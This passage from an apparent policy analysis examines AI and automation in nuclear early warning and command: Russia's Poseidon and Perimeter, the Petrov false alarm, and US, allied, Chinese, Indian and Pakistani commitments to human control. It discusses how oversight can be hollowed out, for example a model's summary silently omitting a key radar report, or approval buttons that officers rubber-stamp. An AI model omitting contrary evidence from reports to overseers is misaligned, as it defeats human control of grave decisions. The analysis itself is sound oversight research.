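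The torpedo's slowness also has an advantage. Because it would take days to arrive, it is useless for a surprise attack on missile silos, and Russia would not need to launch it within minutes of a warning. The president could wait until there was no doubt that Russia was under attack. That safeguard would disappear if Russia sent the torpedoes out early in a crisis so that they would survive, and left them waiting at sea.

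Both Poseidon and the navies watching for it could misidentify what they detect. A drone sent against a city mainly has to navigate accurately, because its target does not move. Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a Russian movement in support of the fleet, said in October 2026 that Poseidon could also strike naval formations. To do that, its software would have to tell a moving aircraft carrier from a tanker by sound. Machine learning suits this task, but no operator would be there to catch a mistake. An opposing navy may mistake a survey drone for a Poseidon, or a test that has gone wrong for an attack. Moscow and Washington agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not cover underwater drones.

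Russia has tested Poseidon but had apparently not put it on combat duty by late 2026. Putin announced that on 28 October 2025 a submarine had released a Poseidon, which had started its reactor at sea for the first time. He did not claim that it had travelled anywhere near its full range. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class built to carry Poseidon, left the shipyard for its first sea trials on 17 August 2026. The navy had expected it to enter service in 2020. It can reportedly carry six of the drones and will join the Pacific Fleet, where a base for them is under construction. Sputnik's Chinese service, in *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), reported Maltsev's view that the submarine would soon enter service, and noted that Putin had said in July that work towards combat duty was still under way. An older submarine, the *Belgorod*, has carried Poseidon in tests.

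Russian programmes are often delayed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that upgrades to long-range missiles and bombers were also well behind schedule. Such delays leave some time to discuss rules for Poseidon before it becomes a routine part of the force, though Russia has shown no sign of wanting to.

### What the 2024 deterrence policy leaves out

The November 2024 policy does not mention AI, automation, Perimeter or Poseidon. It mentions only other countries' uncrewed weapons. It treats a mass drone attack as possible grounds for nuclear use and lists "unmanned combat vehicles of various basing modes" among the risks that Russia wants to deter.

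The policy gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons and calls for centralised command over them, but neither provision is a rule about machines. A president who issues a preliminary command has arguably made a conditional decision to retaliate, which Perimeter then carries out. But the policy has no provision for the president's death, which is the case Perimeter was built for. It also does not specify whether a reserve post may use the automatic mode, or whether a president may switch it on before any attack.

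Russia could answer such questions without abandoning its own principles. Its declared policy is to keep adversaries uncertain about the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use, but that uncertainty does not extend to who decides. Adding a requirement that an officer confirm every launch order would leave the declared ambiguity intact. The policy also allows the president to tell foreign leaders that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons. The Kremlin could use this provision to announce a switch to automatic retaliation, much as the Soviet proposal intended.

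Requiring an officer's confirmation would, however, remove whatever deterrent value Perimeter gains from foreign doubts about human control.

The policy also allows for nuclear use after "reliable data" show that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any of them lands. This is in some tension with Podvig's account of a force that expects to absorb an attack before responding, although the policy permits such a launch without requiring it. The policy does not define "reliable", and it contains no rule on how many kinds of sensor must agree or whether a person must examine the data. For AI, this missing definition probably matters more than the *Khabarovsk* or the mountain bunker, which attract more attention, because warning is the task that best suits machine learning.

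### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide, and he dismissed the alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. He also doubted it because the satellite system had been in service for only about a year and the ground radars had detected nothing, although real missiles would have needed more time to come into their view. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

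Podvig calls the episode more complicated than the usual story of one man saving the world. Petrov could not launch anything, and other officers stood between him and the leadership. If the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions, the most likely result of a wrong report was a mistaken preliminary command. That would still have been dangerous, because relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

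Petrov's doubt was also good statistics. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and it gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099,

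or about 1 per cent. Over a million days there would be one attack and about a hundred false alarms. An engineer could truthfully call this system 99.9 per cent accurate at detecting attacks, and an officer who believed its alarms would nearly always be wrong.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which improvements matter.

| Change to the illustration | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
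| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms come once in 100,000 days | 9% |
| Two independent systems must both report an attack on the same day | 99% |
| The same, but 1% of false alarms affect both systems | 50% |
| One system, in a crisis where the daily chance of attack is one in 1,000 | 91% |

Better detection hardly helps. Adding a second sensor helps a great deal, but much of the benefit disappears if the two systems share even a few causes of error, such as the same training data. The last row is the most worrying. In a severe crisis, an officer would have good reason to believe the same alarm that deserved dismissal a month earlier. But the one-in-1,000 figure is only an estimate of the adversary's intentions, and if fear has inflated it, the officer will be wrongly confident that the alarm is real.

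### Testing a system on attacks that never happened

Engineers can check whether a learned detector mistakes sunlit clouds for rockets by testing it on recordings not used in its training. Showing that it recognises a mass nuclear attack is much harder, because no recording of one exists. A real attack might combine hundreds of missiles with decoys, jamming and blinded satellites, and the attacker would choose the conditions to confuse the defender. Developers can simulate such an attack, but a good score then partly measures how well the detector has learned the simulator.

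Verifying the error rates in the illustration would take a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses no more than one attack in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 realistic attacks with no misses. To be equally confident that it raises a false alarm no more than once in 10,000 days, they would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without one. Replaying old sensor data would save time, but the recordings would contain only the kinds of clouds, satellites and rockets that existed at the time.

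Hand-written warning software has never faced a real attack either, but engineers can inspect its rules. With a trained network, they must rely much more on test results. Retraining makes this worse because an update that fixes one kind of false alarm may introduce another, so years of service without incident before the update are weaker evidence that the updated program is reliable.

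## The United States, Britain and France: a written commitment to human control

The United States has had something close to a rule that a person must examine warning data before the president acts on it since October 2022, when the Biden administration published the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a very similar promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they had submitted that July for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia's 2024 deterrence policy contains no rule on whether a person must examine the data first.

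Congress later put narrower wording into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, and the Trump administration repeated the promise, slightly changed, in its May 2026 report to the next review conference. Both passages appear in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control. Read from the last column back to the second, each row of the table quotes the core of the commitment.

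| Text | Decision concerned | Actions covered | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "maintain a human 'in the loop'", and do so "in all cases" |
| Three-state paper, 2022 | "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "maintain human control and involvement" |
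| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | "decisions by the President with respect to the employment of nuclear weapons" | "execution" | take "positive human actions" |
| US report, May 2026 | "the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" | "informing and executing" | retain "a human 'in the loop'", again "in all cases" |

### What "informing and executing" covers

Executing a decision means carrying out every step between the president's order and the launch. The American commitment also covers an order to stop, because it applies to decisions to "terminate" nuclear use.

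"Informing" covers what happens before the president decides, and for AI this is the more important half of the phrase. It means people have to take part in the critical steps of detecting, confirming and describing an attack. If the promise covered only execution, the president could rely on a machine alone for that information, as long as people carried out the order.

The difficulty is that the review defines neither "critical" nor "in the loop". In 2012 the Pentagon defined a human in the loop for weapons, saying that the system must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". That definition does not help an officer decide what to do with a program's summary of radar tracks, because the program engages no target.

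Officials presumably mean that a person must judge a warning of attack before it reaches the president, as officers at NORAD do. They can't mean the commitment strictly literally, because the United States would have been in breach from the first day. Its satellite warning software already generates alerts automatically, and few things are more critical to informing a president than the first report of an attack. Requiring a person to judge the alert is sensible, but it leaves open how much of the earlier work software may do.

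Suppose NORAD added a language model that turns incoming reports into a paragraph for the officers' conference call. Forty reports arrive. The model uses six and leaves out the rest, including one from a radar that should have detected the reported missiles by now but has found nothing. An officer reads the paragraph, sees that it matches the six reports, and approves it.

The summary almost certainly falls under the commitment, since the president will hear its contents within minutes. It is less clear whether the officer's approval satisfies the commitment. On a loose reading it does, because a person approved the software's output before it reached the president. On a stricter reading, the officer must have had a real chance to reject the paragraph, which requires access to the other 34 reports and enough time to look at them. The officer checked every sentence the model wrote, but nobody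 checked what it had omitted, including the radar report that was the best evidence of a false alarm.

"Critical" is even harder to apply to earlier steps. A program that ranks satellite images of mobile missiles may influence how officers interpret an ambiguous alert days later, though nobody could have known at the time that the ranking would matter. Peacetime planning is easier to supervise. The president approves the guidance for American nuclear plans, the defense secretary approves the plans, and lawyers review them, so several people would see any option that software had helped to draft. Far fewer people would have time to examine an option that software assembled during a crisis.

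The wording does not seem to cover some decisions that could make nuclear war more likely. Dispersing bombers or attacking an early-warning radar with conventional weapons, for example, is not "nuclear weapon employment".

The promise also depends on how much time a president has to decide. In the same passage, the U.S. Department of Defense said that American forces could absorb a first attack and that, in the most plausible scenarios, a president would have time for full deliberation. But the United States keeps the ability to launch while under attack, and a promise that applies "in all cases" must also cover the less plausible scenarios, in which a president would have only minutes to question the software's output.

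### The British and French versions

Britain had already promised, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, to keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows for AI in those systems as long as humans keep political control. The joint paper went further the following month by also covering the information that reaches a leader.

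The word "sovereign" in that paper lets each state keep its own chain of command. The phrase "control and involvement" commits the three governments to both, though the pairing is a little odd because involvement alone could mean as little as having an officer in the room.

Britain also shows that a state can prepare for the loss of its leaders without automating retaliation. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter for the same danger. A British captain would face a terrible decision with almost no information, but a faulty seismic sensor could not trigger retaliation. Britain is less independent in warning, because it hosts one of the radars in the American network and American software may inform a British decision. Britain's promise of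 human control would then depend partly on American practice.

France has added little to the joint commitment. Its government recalled the commitment in its report to the 2026 review conference, under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

### What Congress has put into law

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

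"Positive" means that somebody has to do something before a launch can proceed. This excludes an arrangement in which a machine launches unless an officer stops it, which specialists call having a human "on the loop". The act is therefore at least as clear as the posture review on execution, but its clause on human action does not mention informing the president's decision. If a model sent its summary straight to the president with no officer reviewing it, the Pentagon could argue that it had complied because people would still carry out any resulting order.

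The act also has little force, because a statement of policy creates no penalty and withholds no money. A bill introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Section 1638 is still more durable than the posture review, because a new administration can't drop it simply by publishing a different document.

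More recent proposals focus on talks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists those before Congress on 19 November 2026. By then, the House and Senate armed services committees had each completed a defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House committee wanted the Pentagon to report on its support for arms control, including any recommendations for a future multilateral agreement. The Senate committee asked for a briefing on existing and possible measures to reduce nuclear and space risks involving Russia and China. A separate bill would give the State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre, which dates from 1987, a firmer legal basis. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of these provisions would regulate AI. They might help start talks, but they would not settle what "informing" means.

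### Whether the 2022 promise still stands

No formal posture review has replaced the one from 2022. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a new one, and he praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). That policy came from the 2018 review, which did not mention AI in American nuclear forces. The Pentagon began a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead. Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee that it would examine whether American forces were sufficient against Russia and China together (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026).

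Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the results in August. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that they described more limited nuclear options for regional wars and confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same. The human-control promise could still change, because declaratory policy concerns when the United States would use nuclear weapons, and the promise comes from a different part of the 2022 review, at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised use.

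The May 2026 report is better evidence that the promise survives, but it omits the words "all actions critical to". This may be only an editorial cut, but it could weaken the promise. The old wording requires a person in every critical action, while a single person somewhere between the sensors and the president might satisfy the new wording. The cut could also broaden the promise, because without the word "critical" it might cover every piece of information a president receives. The administration has not publicly explained which meaning it intends.

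The new review is unlikely to clear this up, because Colby said the Pentagon would not release it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Governments have good reasons to keep nuclear plans secret, but in the 2022 paper the three allies also committed to "transparency of nuclear policy, doctrine, and budgeting". The United States told the 2026 conference that it routinely publishes its nuclear security policies, most recently in its new defence and security strategies. Those strategies are poor substitutes for a posture review. The defence strategy, for example, does not mention China's nuclear forces, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted.

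The turn towards limited options probably also increases the demand for AI. Correll wanted to give the president "decision space for any conceivable escalation scenario", with choices ranging from non-kinetic and conventional operations to nuclear ones. A president choosing among many small strikes during a regional war needs to know far more about the battlefield than one deciding whether to answer a massive attack. Much of that knowledge would come from conventional command systems, which are adopting AI with fewer restrictions.

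### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Strategic Command's leaders have described their aims for AI in general terms. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes two of them. In October 2024 the commander at the time argued that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, and saw potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor called AI and machine learning "integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they enable "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". Interpretation is much closer to informing a decision than analysis, which could mean counting and sorting.

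Budgets do not show how far this has gone, because there seems to be no public figure for AI within the estimated $154 billion for NC3 from 2025 to 2034. Some of the AI spending would probably be in contracts for satellites, ground stations and software, where a legislator could easily miss it. The NC3 total averages about $15 billion a year. By comparison, the Energy Department requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2027, and the Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile would receive $1.7 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*.

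In missile warning, a hardware decision can lead to more automation. *Space Force Retires Aging Warning Satellites* (Bridges, 2026) reports that launch dates for new warning satellites have slipped to as late as 2029, and that the Space Force has proposed cancelling its planned polar satellites in favour of others in lower orbits. A satellite in low orbit covers less of the Earth and soon passes out of view of a launch, so software has to hand each missile's track from one satellite to the next. Hand-written rules may be enough for this. But more satellites also produce more data than officers can examine, and Strategic Command hopes AI will solve that problem.

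The officials have a reasonable case. A report that nobody has time to read can be as dangerous as a misleading summary, and if software sorts the data faster, officers may have longer to think. Supporters of military AI also see no contradiction between using it to help people decide and leaving the decision to them. In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, expected AI to automate some of the steps between sensors and weapons. The report also recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

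The benefit depends on what officers do with better software, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1 per cent of a program's summaries contain a serious error and officers catch 90 per cent of those errors. One bad summary in 1,000 then gets through. A new program makes serious errors in only 0.2 per cent of its summaries, but officers have come to trust it and catch only 40 per cent of them:

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or 1.2 bad summaries in 1,000.

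The result is slightly worse even though the software is five times better. If officers had kept catching 90 per cent of its errors, only 0.2 in 1,000 would have got through. Spending on training and testing officers may therefore improve safety as much as spending on the model.

### The warnings from Shanahan and the Arms Control Association

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and is hardly an opponent of military AI. In September 2026 he argued in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the most consequential risks "may not come from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons" (Shanahan, 2026). He was more worried that AI would speed up decisions, shape what commanders believe and increasingly act on people's behalf.

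Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the equipment that makes it possible. The distinction helps explain why a promise of human control can be true and still give limited protection, since the president can keep full authority while new software changes nearly all the information the president receives. Shanahan expects advanced models to increase automation bias, and he also warns of a more insidious problem he calls "epistemic capture". The term suggests a commander whose whole picture of events comes from the machine, with no independent source to check it against. That would be worse than automation bias, because an officer who trusts a screen too much can still call someone to check what it shows.

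He also includes the conventional intelligence and decision-support systems that surround nuclear forces. The 2022 promise covers these systems only if officials regard their output as critical to informing the president, which officials have little reason to do in peacetime.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, accepts the human-in-the-loop principle but calls it "insufficient" in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to the principle. He worries that commanders under pressure will choose from options written by an algorithm and overlook a more creative way out. In his July speech, he added that speed could weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the final decision.

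Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These could stop a software agent from sending a command it has no authority to send. They would do little about the summary with the missing radar report, because the model took no forbidden action. His other suggestion, to move away from prompt retaliation, deals with that case better because it gives officers time to find the missing report. But it faces an objection about deterrence that better software will not resolve. The Pentagon argued in the 2022 review that lowering alert levels further could tempt an adversary to attack, or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure.

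The warnings are forecasts about systems that outsiders can't inspect. The same secrecy weakens the officials' reassurances, because there is no public record of how often American warning officers overrule their software or how often they are right to do so.

### What a contractor has to build

A programme manager has to turn "a human in the loop" into a requirement that a contractor can meet. The cheapest solution is a screen with a summary and an "accept" button. The system cannot pass the summary on until an officer presses the button, and the log will record a human approval for every summary passed on.

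A stricter manager could require the screen to show which reports the model left out, and could keep separate access to the raw sensor data. Before accepting the system, testers would plant errors and omissions in realistic exercises and count how many the officers caught at the pace of a crisis. If the officers missed too many, the system would fail the test, even though a person had approved every summary.

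Both managers could truthfully tell Congress that they had followed the 2022 promise. Public evidence doesn't show which approach the Pentagon has taken, and the general statements from Strategic Command are not evidence of a breach. But the incentives favour the button. A command that wants "decision advantage" will notice every second an extra check takes, but will see the benefit only when the check is needed. Because the promise is worded so loosely, the people who write contracts and acceptance tests decide much of what the doctrine means.

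American practice already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm a warning of attack. This rule is much harder to interpret loosely than a commitment to human control, because an engineer can tell at once whether a design meets it. A comparable rule for AI might require an officer to see the original data from both kinds of sensor and agree with any machine-written assessment before it goes to the president.

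## China, India and Pakistan: what they say about AI in nuclear forces

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has not published a commitment like the American one that people must take part in informing the leader's decision. The lack of one hardly mattered for decades, because a force that retaliates only after being hit depends little on its warning system.

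That may be changing. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads and the fastest-growing arsenal of any nuclear power. China has been building 320 missile silos in three desert fields since 2020. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, still far fewer than the United States has. The Pentagon also reports that China has loaded over 100 of the new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of loading on that scale in commercial satellite images.

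According to the Pentagon, China probably had five early-warning satellites in early 2025. It also practises launch on warning, which Chinese officers call an "early warning counterstrike". In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would kill its troops in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the missiles were nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues do not think such evidence proves a formal change of posture. They think China may just as likely want its forces to be able to survive a surprise attack by dispersing and launching quickly in a crisis, though not necessarily on warning.

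According to China's April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raises the alert level when the country is under nuclear threat. China then launches a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a missile still in flight. If it does, China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is only as reliable as its sensors and software, because a false alarm could lead China to start a nuclear war while its leaders believed they were keeping that promise.

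### "Relevant weapon systems"

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its view of military AI in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). On strategic security, it asked countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to prevent "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", the loss of mutual trust and damage to the global strategic balance. It also called for humans to control "relevant weapon systems" and be able to suspend them at any time.

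The word "nuclear" does not appear in the Chinese paper. Its language about strategic balance plainly bears on nuclear forces, but it is unclear whether a missile-warning computer is a "relevant" system. American commitments deal mainly with the danger that a machine acts or misleads without a person to stop it. The Chinese paper gives at least as much attention to the danger that a powerful state will use AI to gain an advantage over others, which a promise of human control would not prevent.

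In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Its nuclear section describes improvements in early warning, command and control, and rapid response. A separate section on military AI calls for "human primacy" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but contains no rule on AI in nuclear command.

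*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) treats this return to the broader formula as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. That may be right, but the wording is so close to that of 2021 that officials may simply have reused an approved phrase. The white paper does not withdraw what Xi agreed to, but it does not repeat it either, although it was an obvious place to do so.

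### Hidden missiles and better sensors

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University explained China's worry about AI in a 2018 report that Saalman summarises. They argued that AI could threaten a country by making its retaliation less credible, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. They thought American work on tracking mobile missile launchers was already raising that fear in China and Russia. A threatened state could attack the sensors, mislead the software that interprets their data, or use decoys. But Chen and Zhu expected such measures to deepen insecurity on both sides, until leaders had to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

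Better tracking threatens a small force more than a large one. Some invented figures illustrate this, on the assumption that the attack on each launcher is an independent event.

| Mobile launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 400 | 90% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 400 | 98% | 8 | 0.03% |

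After the same improvement in tracking, the larger force can still retaliate reliably, while the smaller one has only about an even chance of doing so. Any surviving missiles must also get past missile defences, which is one reason for the white paper's strong objection to the American Golden Dome programme. The assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' is also doubtful, because a single advance in recognition software could expose every launcher of one type, and a single good decoy could protect them all.

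China has six submarines that carry ballistic missiles and India has three, and only some are at sea at any time. A navy with only one such submarine on patrol loses its whole sea-based deterrent if an enemy can track that submarine.

Kristensen and colleagues think the fear is exaggerated in China's case. They consider it impossible for even a large adversary to destroy all of China's launchers, many of which sit in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Some Chinese writers are also more optimistic. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could reassure states that mistrust each other, and that a country could strengthen its silos. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and help check compliance with arms control agreements.

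The table also suggests why China may treat openness as a danger. An attacker who knows that there are 50 launchers, and roughly where they operate, can judge how large a task it would be to destroy them and can tell when none are left. In its white paper, China insists that transparency be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and under present conditions it gives priority to "transparency in intentions and policies". Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought more detailed disclosure had never been likely.

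But a rule about AI in nuclear command would be a statement of policy. China could promise that officers will examine every warning before it reaches the Central Military Commission, and that promise would not reveal the location of any missile. By the white paper's standard, China should be willing to publish something like this.

### Doctrine in India and Pakistan

India published the outline of its doctrine in January 2003. A Political Council chaired by the prime minister is "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". An Executive Council under the national security adviser supplies information for the decision and carries out the Political Council's orders. India threatens massive retaliation and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, though it may use them to answer a major biological or chemical attack.

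India's 2003 nuclear doctrine does not mention AI, and later official papers contain very little about it. Saalman found that a defence ministry task force in 2018 listed nuclear warfare among the fields AI might affect but gave no specifics, and that a long official survey of military AI in 2022 did not contain the word "nuclear". The discussion has come instead from academics and retired officers. Prakash Menon, a retired general, urged India in 2023 to declare that it would not let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Such a declaration would fit easily into the existing doctrine, which already reserves the launch decision for the Political Council. A rule for the Executive Council would probably matter more, because machine-written assessments would enter the decision process there.

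Pakistan has no comparable single document. It refuses to renounce first use because India's conventional forces are stronger, and it has developed short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. In an interview published in 2002, Khalid Kidwai, then head of the staff that plans for Pakistan's nuclear forces, listed situations that might lead to nuclear use, including the loss of a large part of the country's territory or of its land or air forces.

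On conventional weapons, Khan (2026) reports in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that Pakistan is among the more vocal supporters of a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, while India prefers flexible norms that keep its technological options open. She notes that neither government has signalled support for autonomous decisions on nuclear use. This gives them some common ground, although it does not amount to a commitment to rule out such decisions.

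Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, supply the warhead estimates below.

| State | Warheads, January 2026 | First use | Nearest published position on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 620 | Renounced | "Relevant" weapons under human control; the 2024 understanding with Washington on nuclear use |
| India | About 190 | Renounced, with an exception for biological and chemical attacks | Only the Political Council may authorise use; no mention of AI |
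| Pakistan | About 170 | Kept open | Support for binding limits on autonomous weapons in general |

### Seven minutes, and missiles with two uses

A ballistic missile would take about seven minutes to fly between Delhi and Islamabad, compared with up to thirty minutes for one aimed at the United States. Over a short distance *d*, a missile on the lowest-energy path coasts for roughly √(2*d*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The two cities are about 680 kilometres apart, which gives some 370 seconds, and the engine burn adds about a minute.

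Radar operators might need a minute or two to establish the missile's track. If a second kind of sensor must confirm the attack and an officer must then check the data, hardly any time remains to reach a prime minister. This makes automated assessment more tempting than it is for the United States, but it leaves people less time to catch the software's mistakes.

If either country can retaliate after an attack, it does not have to decide within seven minutes whether to launch. India has traditionally stored warheads apart from their launchers, which made a hasty launch difficult. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that India may have begun to put a small number of warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols. India also now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which suggests that it may fit warheads to them in peacetime. IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*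 notes that the Indian government has acknowledged neither the estimate nor any change of doctrine. A submarine at sea can make waiting safer, because it should survive an attack on land bases. Land-based missiles with warheads already fitted make a quick launch possible, so the quality of warning software matters far more with them.

Both countries also have missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Machine learning may help to identify an incoming missile's type from its speed and path, but the path does not show which warhead a dual-use missile carries. The attacker has a similar problem, since a strike meant to ground an air force may also destroy aircraft with a nuclear role.

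An accident in March 2022 showed how much the circumstances matter. India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile by mistake, and it landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It was peacetime, and one missile made little sense as an attack.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles, drones and artillery. On 10 May Indian missiles hit several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of Pakistan's army and its nuclear planning staff. The two countries' directors of military operations agreed on a ceasefire by hotline the same day.

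Kristensen and Korda call this the most significant armed conflict between India and Pakistan in decades. Some of the air and missile bases that India struck probably have nuclear missions. Kristensen and Korda say both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

There is some public evidence of autonomous systems. India used Israeli-made Harop drones, which circle an area before diving onto a target and can home in on radar signals. Its government also credited Akashteer, an automated network that combines radar data and directs air defence units. An Indian general later said that the army had used AI applications to process intelligence. None of this establishes that a Harop chose a target without an operator, or how much Akashteer relies on machine learning. Governments also like to praise domestically made weapons, so their descriptions warrant some scepticism.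 No public evidence links AI to either side's nuclear forces during the conflict.

The most visible use of AI may have been a fake video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets picked it up.

The rest is inference about the next conflict. Khan argues that automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting could leave commanders only seconds to verify a threat, and that a misread radar track or a false signal could lead to retaliation before politicians can intervene. She cites May 2025 as proof that crises between India and Pakistan escalate quickly, but she does not name an AI system that made this one escalate faster.

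The strike on Nur Khan shows what that conflict could look like. A Pakistani officer might see missiles approaching a base near the nuclear headquarters while drones probe the radars and some communications fail. India might be trying to keep Pakistan's aircraft on the ground, or it might be starting to destroy Pakistan's ability to retaliate, and all three observations fit both explanations. A program that combined them and reported a "probable attack on nuclear forces" would be inferring India's intentions from ambiguous evidence, yet its report would seem more certain than the separate observations. The report would also bring to mind one of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use. If a general then advised nuclear use, a human would still be in the loop, but the advice would rest partly on the program's inference.

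Both governments held back, even though drones and automated defences were already in use. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and both governments are adding more such systems. In February 2026 the Pakistan Air Force completed an exercise, Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones under electronic attack.

### Sethi's four pathways

In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear strategist at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, describes four ways military AI can lead to instability.

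AI can combine data from many sensors to find mobile missiles and perhaps submarines, and can speed up strikes against them. A state that fears losing its forces may keep them on high alert even in peacetime. Chen and Zhu made much the same argument at Tsinghua eight years earlier. This overlap is good evidence that analysts in both countries take the fear seriously, though it is weak evidence of how well the tracking works.

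**Doubt about the command system.** Cyberattackers could steal information about nuclear forces, and a fake video could show a leader threatening nuclear war. The May 2025 fake was a mild version of this. Sethi adds that quantum computers might break the encryption that protects launch orders, though quantum computing is separate from AI and is developing on its own timetable.

**Less time to decide.** Like Boulanin and colleagues, Sethi worries that faster analysis also speeds up the fighting. She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

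A state may threaten to use nuclear weapons early if it thinks its rival is far ahead in AI. If it overrates its own AI, it may become too confident of victory and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

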